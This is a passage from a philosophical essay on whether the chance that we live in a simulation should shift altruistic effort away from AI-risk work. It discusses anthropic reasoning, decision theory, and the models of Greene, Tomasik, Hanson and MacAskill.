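Treutlein cites a 2011 draft by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz for the clash with the best advance plan, but not for the sure loss. The draft is about an absent-minded driver who comes to two identical intersections and cannot remember at either whether he has already passed one. In the version in the LessWrong article *Absentminded driver*, he gets nothing for exiting at the first intersection, $4 for the second and $1 for driving past both. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². The best plan is to continue with probability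 2/3, which earns about $1.33 on average.

A driver who follows this plan reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the intersections he reaches are first ones. Suppose he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and also assumes that he will decide the same way at the other one. He will conclude that he should continue with probability 1/3, which earns only $1 on average. The same double counting inflates the hinge's advantage under self-indication and evidential decision theory.

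In *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), Schwarz traced the paradox to the "thirder" view, the counterpart of self-indication in a related puzzle, rather than to self-sampling. He found no paradox for "halfers", whose view corresponds to self-sampling. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), probably the published version of the draft Treutlein cites, he showed that pairing each view with causal or evidential decision theory gives four different solutions. This supports Treutlein's general point that a rule for belief has to be judged together with a rule for choice.

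### Do copies and originals choose together?

Another commenter on MacAskill's post argued that people in an ancestor simulation should still try to reduce existential risk, because their decision is tied to that of the original people. The original people's efforts allowed the civilisation to survive and eventually run the simulation.

The strength of this tie depends on the kind of simulation. It is strong for a faithful copy, which reasons as the original did, but weaker if the simulators changed people's characters to see how history might have gone. A bystander generated from stored records may have no particular original at all. Certainty also weakens the tie. Someone who is sure that humanity's descendants are simulating them already knows that the originals survived, so their choice gives them no new evidence of that. The tie matters to an evidential decision theorist who thinks they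 may still be an original. It can matter even to someone who is certain they are simulated if they follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have looked best before they had any evidence.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Our Universe A Newcomb’s Paradox Simulation?*, presents the tie as a dilemma. If we choose longtermism, people like us probably chose it too, their civilisation survived to run countless simulations, and we are almost certainly in one. If we choose to enjoy ourselves, people like us probably did the same and no civilisation lasted long enough to run simulations, so we are the originals and have given up our future.

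One commenter on the post doubted that simulations depend on longtermists, since aliens or an AI with other goals might also simulate twenty-first-century Earth. The commenter also argued that causal and evidential decision theory would agree about the dilemma. Their reasoning was that if humanity survives only when you act as a longtermist, and simulations exist only if humanity survives, then you cannot both pursue pleasure and be in a simulation. That is correct if you are choosing a policy for yourself and all your copies, as the commenter assumes. But a causal decision theorist who thinks they may be a copy would reject that description of the choice because, in their view, the originals acted long ago and a copy who pursues pleasure cannot change what the originals did.

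### What a causal decision theorist can say

A causal decision theorist who rejects the tie can still agree with Treutlein about the two worlds by adopting self-indication. They then choose the action in the best advance plan without claiming to control their copies. The drawback is that self-indication strongly favours populous worlds. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" uses it to tell physicists that they need not test two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times more observers is almost certainly true. Self-indication also favours worlds with enormous numbers of copies of us, which are the worlds where value is most likely to lie mostly inside simulations, as in Shulman's exception.

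They could instead keep self-sampling and deny that they need to follow the best advance plan. The planner decides what all 1,001 people in the hinge world do, while each of those people decides only what one of them does, so it is not surprising that their choices differ. The sure loss also does not show that any individual bet was foolish. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gains by confessing, but both can end up worse off than if they had kept quiet, and causal decision theorists already accept that result. This defence works better for selfish copies than for altruists. Altruists all want to maximise the same total, so they have good reason to avoid a rule that predictably reduces it.

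A causal decision theorist could also accept the discount and ask how large it is. If an original can expect to save a trillion future people and there are 1,000 copies, someone who doesn't know whether they are the original or a copy can still expect to save about a billion. The discount cancels the value of working on existential risk only when there are about as many copies as future people the original can expect to save.

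## Should the chance of being simulated move effort away from AI risk?

The chance of being simulated is a reason to stop working on AI risk only if some other work would keep more of its value in a simulation. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill briefly gave three reasons why the case for AI safety and existential risk work is much weaker if we are in a simulation. The simulated future is probably short. Prolonging it would not add to the total amount of experience, because the simulators would run another simulation afterwards. People in a simulation are also probably missing some crucial consideration about how to act.

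### Why a simulation might end early

The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, gives the most detailed reason to expect a simulation to end early. If simulated people build ancestor simulations, the simulators' computers have to do the extra computation. If those simulations contain further simulations, and so on, the program may never finish, and programmers usually terminate such programs. The simulators could instead change the laws of physics or people's psychology so that nobody builds such simulations, but this would spoil an experiment meant to show how history might really have gone.

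Tomasik adds that simulators can run many short simulations with the resources needed for one long one. He expects most simulations to be short-lived, as most computer processes and companies are. A long simulation would also drift further from the history that the simulators wanted to study.

These are good reasons to doubt that a simulated civilisation would last for billions of years, but they don't show that it would end when it built advanced AI. Greene points out that even a gigantic computer proving theorems needs a limited and predictable amount of computation, whereas nested ancestor simulations have no natural limit. On this account, the danger comes from running ancestor simulations, which a civilisation might choose never to do.

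Greene argues for that restraint with the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who can simulate her own past millions of times. Any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program is terminated. Margaret values running it at +1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it at 0. Since her copies reason as she does, deciding to run it is evidence that she is a copy about to be terminated, and deciding against it is evidence that she is the original. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it. Under causal decision theory, there may be no stable answer, because running the program looks worse the more confident she is that she will run it. Greene thinks humanity would face much the same choice, with far more to lose than to gain. If that is right, termination is an additional existential risk for people in a simulation to avoid.

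Work on AI risk could also matter even if the simulation has a short future. If AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years and the simulation would have run for another fifty, preventing the catastrophe would give billions of people decades more life. The work loses all its value only if the simulation would have ended by the time of the catastrophe anyway. That is a serious possibility if the simulators are interested mainly in the run-up to advanced AI, but such an early end would also make near-term help less valuable. Saving a child might add sixty years of life in the unsimulated world but only five in a simulation with five years left.

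### What the simulators would do next

MacAskill's point about later simulations matters only to people who judge outcomes by the total amount of experience. An AI catastrophe in a simulation would still kill the people in it, and another simulation would not bring them back.

Even on a view that counts only totals, the simulators would need a fixed computing budget and would need to spend what they saved on lives about as good as ours. Tomasik works through a similar problem for people who want to reduce wild animal suffering. Suppose a simulation contains 10,000 units of animal experience for every unit of human experience, and people shrink the animal population by 90%. If the simulators spend all the savings on more simulations of the same kind, they can run almost ten times as many, and total animal experience falls by less than 0.1%. But simulators who run experiments may need only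 a certain number of runs, and they might use the spare computing power for something that involves little or no experience.

Greene considers the related idea that ending a simulation is less bad because sentient life would continue elsewhere. Greene replies that many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite, so life would also continue elsewhere if unsimulated humanity died out. This reply addresses lives that would exist either way, but not MacAskill's point about lives that would exist only because our simulation had ended.

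If the simulators replace lost lives, saving lives in the near term is also worth less, because longer lives use computing power that could go to somebody else. Relieving pain is less affected, since it makes existing lives better without necessarily making them longer. MacAskill's argument therefore favours relieving pain over saving lives in the near term, as well as over existential risk work.

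### Unknown considerations

People in a simulation may well be missing something important, but they can't infer from this what to do instead of AI safety. They could be just as wrong about helping people in the near term, for example because the distant people they are trying to help are not simulated in any detail.

The missing consideration might be that simulated people could affect the outside world through what the simulators learn from them. Tomasik finds this weak because advanced simulators could do most of their science better with AI than with simulated worlds full of primates, and one simulation among many teaches them about as much as one response to a survey of 5,000 people. The simulators might also have terrible values, in which case helping them would be a mistake.

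### Why the size of the future can drop out

The strongest case for moving effort away from AI risk is that near-term help may happen many times over. If a person has copies in many simulations and they all help somebody nearby, somebody benefits in every simulation, while work on the long-run future succeeds only in the unsimulated world.

Suppose that *H* people live at the hinge and that each can raise the chance of a future of *T* lives by *d*. A fraction *f* of those lives are simulations of the *H* people, in worlds with no long future. Each person then has *fT*/*H* copies. The original's work on the long-run future is worth *dT* lives, so the gain per copy is:

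*dT* ÷ (*fT*/*H*) = *dH*/*f*

*T* cancels out because a future a thousand times larger contains a thousand times as many lives to save and simulated copies who can't save them.

With ten billion people at the hinge, a *d* of one in a trillion and an *f* of one in a million, the gain is 10,000 lives per copy. The result depends heavily on *f*:

| *f* | Copies of each person if *T* is 10³⁰ | Future lives saved per copy |
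|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| 10⁻² | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10⁻¹ | 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |

If the same effort could save one life nearby, near-term help does more good when *f* is above 1%. If it could save 1,000 lives nearby, that threshold falls to 0.001%, which is still ten times the one in a million assumed above.

The break-even point also depends on *d*. If someone can raise humanity's chance of survival by more than one in ten billion for the cost of saving one life nearby, near-term help does less good than reducing extinction risk at any *f*, because *f* can't exceed 1. An increase that large would save, on average, more than one of the ten billion people already alive.

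The cancellation may fail if there is a chance that nobody ever runs simulations. Suppose that chance is 10% and *T* is 10³⁰. Someone who gives that possibility its full 10% and counts only what their own act causes can expect to save at least 10¹⁷ future lives. That number grows with *T*, so the size of the future matters again.

The cancellation returns if we add up what all the copies do. Near-term help then happens about 10¹⁴ times if there are simulations and once if there are none, so a 10% chance of no simulations raises the gain per copy only from 10,000 lives to about 11,000. Self-indication gives the same result, because it makes the world without copies extremely improbable. Counting copies together restored the hinge's importance compared with other times in Treutlein's example, but it also makes near-term help a serious alternative to AI risk work.

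### Tomasik's model

*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* reaches the same result with more variables. "Future fanaticism" is Tomasik's name for the view that effects on people and animals today are negligible compared with effects on the far future. He says he started thinking about the subject after Pablo Stafforini observed that human extinction is a much less serious prospect if our descendants might run ancestor simulations.

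Tomasik measures experience in years of typical human life, and gives less weight to simpler minds. Suppose a planet whose inhabitants are about to colonise space contains *E* of these years over the next century or two, and the civilisation's later computers will contain *N* on average. *F* is the fraction of *N* that comes from simulations of whole planets at that same early stage. He assumes that civilisations simulate humans roughly in proportion to how common humans are. Someone who seems to live on such a planet then has a probability of *E*/(*E* + *FN*) of being unsimulated.

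Far-future work can affect *N* years of experience, but only if the person is unsimulated. Near-term help can affect *E* years either way. Two further factors enter the comparison. Intensity is how much more it matters to influence a year of future digital experience than a year of present experience. The discount reflects how much harder it is to do reliable good in the far future. The value of far-future work divided by the value of near-term help is then:

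intensity × discount ÷ (*E*/*N* + *F*)

Tomasik thinks *E*/*N* may be below 10⁻³⁰. Unless *F* is similarly small, *E*/*N* makes no difference, and the size of the future drops out of the formula. If *F* is known, he gets the same formula whether he uses self-sampling with causal decision theory or counts all the copies together.

The simpler model is a special case in which the intensity is 1 and the discount is *dH*, or 0.01. This discount compares the share of the future that one person can affect with the share of the present that they help by saving one life. Dividing 0.01 by 10⁻⁶ gives 10,000, as before.

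Tomasik's own estimates are more favourable to the far future:

| Quantity | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10⁴ | Perhaps 0.01% of future experience will be 100 million times as intense as ours |
| Discount | 10⁻³ | A factor of 0.1 for uncertainty about which acts help, and 0.01 because later generations or AI may override our values |
| *F* | 10⁻⁶ | Perhaps 10⁻⁴ of future experience will be in ancestor simulations, with 1% of those covering the relevant period |

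These figures make far-future work ten million times as valuable as near-term help. He stressed that they were rough, and said that *F* alone could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵. He still thought a risk-neutral altruist would probably favour mostly far-future work, but he preferred a mix of far-future work, near-term help and research on the question itself.

His figures also limit the simulation objection. If simulators were so fascinated by the hinge that every ancestor simulation covered it, *F* would rise a hundredfold, and far-future work would still be 100,000 times as valuable as near-term help. Even if all future experience were in such simulations, far-future work would be ten times as valuable. Near-term help can be more valuable only if the intensity or the discount is also lower. With an intensity of 1, for example, it is more valuable when *F* is above 0.1%.

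Tomasik wants above all to reduce suffering, and would probably prefer that humanity not colonise space. The far-future work he has in mind is spreading concern for simulated animals, which later generations could easily abandon. He notes that preventing extinction may deserve a smaller discount because its effects are more likely to last. Dropping the discount factor of 0.01 entirely would raise his ratio from ten million to a billion.

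### Where the model fails

If most simulated worlds have long futures, their inhabitants can affect those futures, and the case for existential risk work is largely restored. Tomasik treats this as a case in which *F* is almost zero, since the early stage would be a tiny part of each long simulation, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of this. He adds that a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can hold, so simulated futures should matter less in total than unsimulated ones.

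*F* might also be tiny if computing power became so abundant that a civilisation needed only a very small share of it to run every interesting simulation of its past. Tomasik guesses that *F* would probably stay above 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰ even then, because a few civilisations would value ancestor simulations for their own sake. An *F* of 10⁻¹⁵ would raise his ratio to 10¹⁶.

Simulations strengthen the case for near-term help much less if simulated people are not conscious, or if a thousand identical lives matter little more than one. They strengthen it more if our world has simulated copies but no unsimulated original, because nobody like us could then affect a long future. Tomasik also mentions the more exotic possibility that fundamental physics involves suffering. If someone could change that permanently, it would matter more than any amount of help in simulations.

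A simulation might also be too small to include the people that near-term help is meant for. The computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth could instead simulate a single person billions of times. Tomasik doubts that most copies of any given person are in single-person simulations, because simulators would probably choose many different people and would find it hard to fake friends and relatives convincingly. He leaves such small simulations out of *F*, and thinks they justify giving only slightly more weight to people nearby.

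### Hanson's advice

Hanson drew practical conclusions from the simulation argument fifteen years before Tomasik's essay. He advised people who might be in a simulation to live more for today, because their world is more likely to end soon, and to care less about distant people, because some of them may be fake. He also advised them to take part in pivotal events and try to keep those events going, since the simulators might lose interest afterwards. He suggested being entertaining and keeping any famous people nearby happy, in case one is a visitor from outside the simulation.

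Hanson used "should" to mean whatever satisfies ordinary human wants, such as living longer, avoiding pain, being well thought of and having influence. He included wanting other people to live long and avoid pain, but much of his advice is about how to avoid being removed from the simulation. An altruist has no special reason to keep themselves in it. If the simulators would replace them with someone equally happy, an altruist who cares only about total happiness has no reason to try to stay.

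Some of the advice still applies to altruists in a different form. The advice to live for today becomes a reason to help people soon, and the possibility that some people are fake becomes a reason to help those more likely to be conscious. Taking part in pivotal events could mean working on AI risk, although an altruist would do so mainly in case the events are real.

Hanson's advice to keep pivotal events going could also be a reason to slow AI development. If a simulation of the run-up to advanced AI would end soon after the AI arrived, a year's delay might give billions of simulated people another year of life. The delay would gain nothing if the simulators had fixed the end date in advance, or if they would otherwise put the computing power to equally good use.

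### Saving for later, and research

MacAskill's base-rate and inductive arguments favour saving money, building a movement of altruists and doing research. His simulation argument fits badly with this advice. If we are in a simulation that ends in fifty years, a fund meant for people two centuries from now will help no one, though the money could have helped people before the simulation ended.

Even a modest yearly chance of shutdown would greatly reduce the expected value of a long-term fund. If a simulation had a 1% chance of ending each year, MacAskill's 17,000-fold growth over 200 years would fall to about 2,300-fold on average. At 5%, the fund would be worth less on average than the original sum. MacAskill accepts the general principle in his 2022 chapter, where he treats the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in as a reason to discount the future, separate from how influential each time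 is.

His reply to Shulman gave a reason to save instead, but that reason matters only if we are not simulated. If we are in a simulation that will end soon, saving is worse than either near-term help or AI risk work that could prevent a catastrophe before the simulation ends.

Research is less exposed to an early end if it produces results quickly. A few years' work on how simulations affect priorities could change what altruists do before advanced AI arrives, whereas a programme to improve moral philosophy over centuries is as exposed as a long-term fund. Better estimates of *f* would be especially useful to people who count their copies together, because the value of *f* could move them from AI risk to near-term help. The estimates would be much less useful to a causal decision theorist who already thinks there is a decent chance that no simulations exist.

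### What MacAskill works on now

MacAskill himself has moved towards work on AI. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he now works on "AGI preparedness" at Forethought, a research centre on AI strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a human. He takes seriously the possibility that it will arrive within three to five years and set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. He aims to find neglected problems that might be about as important as AI takeover or engineered pandemics, and to work out what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

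He recommended slowing the intelligence explosion, because human institutions cannot speed up to match it. He also recommended helping people quickly make good use of AI advice. He expected governments to adopt such advice much more slowly than companies would.

MacAskill said his priorities changed because AI had progressed, because early work on AI alignment had turned out to be influential, and because these questions suited his training in philosophy. None of these reasons is a reply to the simulation objection, and neither are his reasons for changing his mind about the hinge claim.

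He still thinks people can leave many problems until they have superintelligent AI that shares their goals and can help solve them, though some decisions will come too early for that. Since he expects this AI within years or decades, an early end to a simulation threatens this kind of waiting much less than it threatens a fund meant to grow for two centuries.
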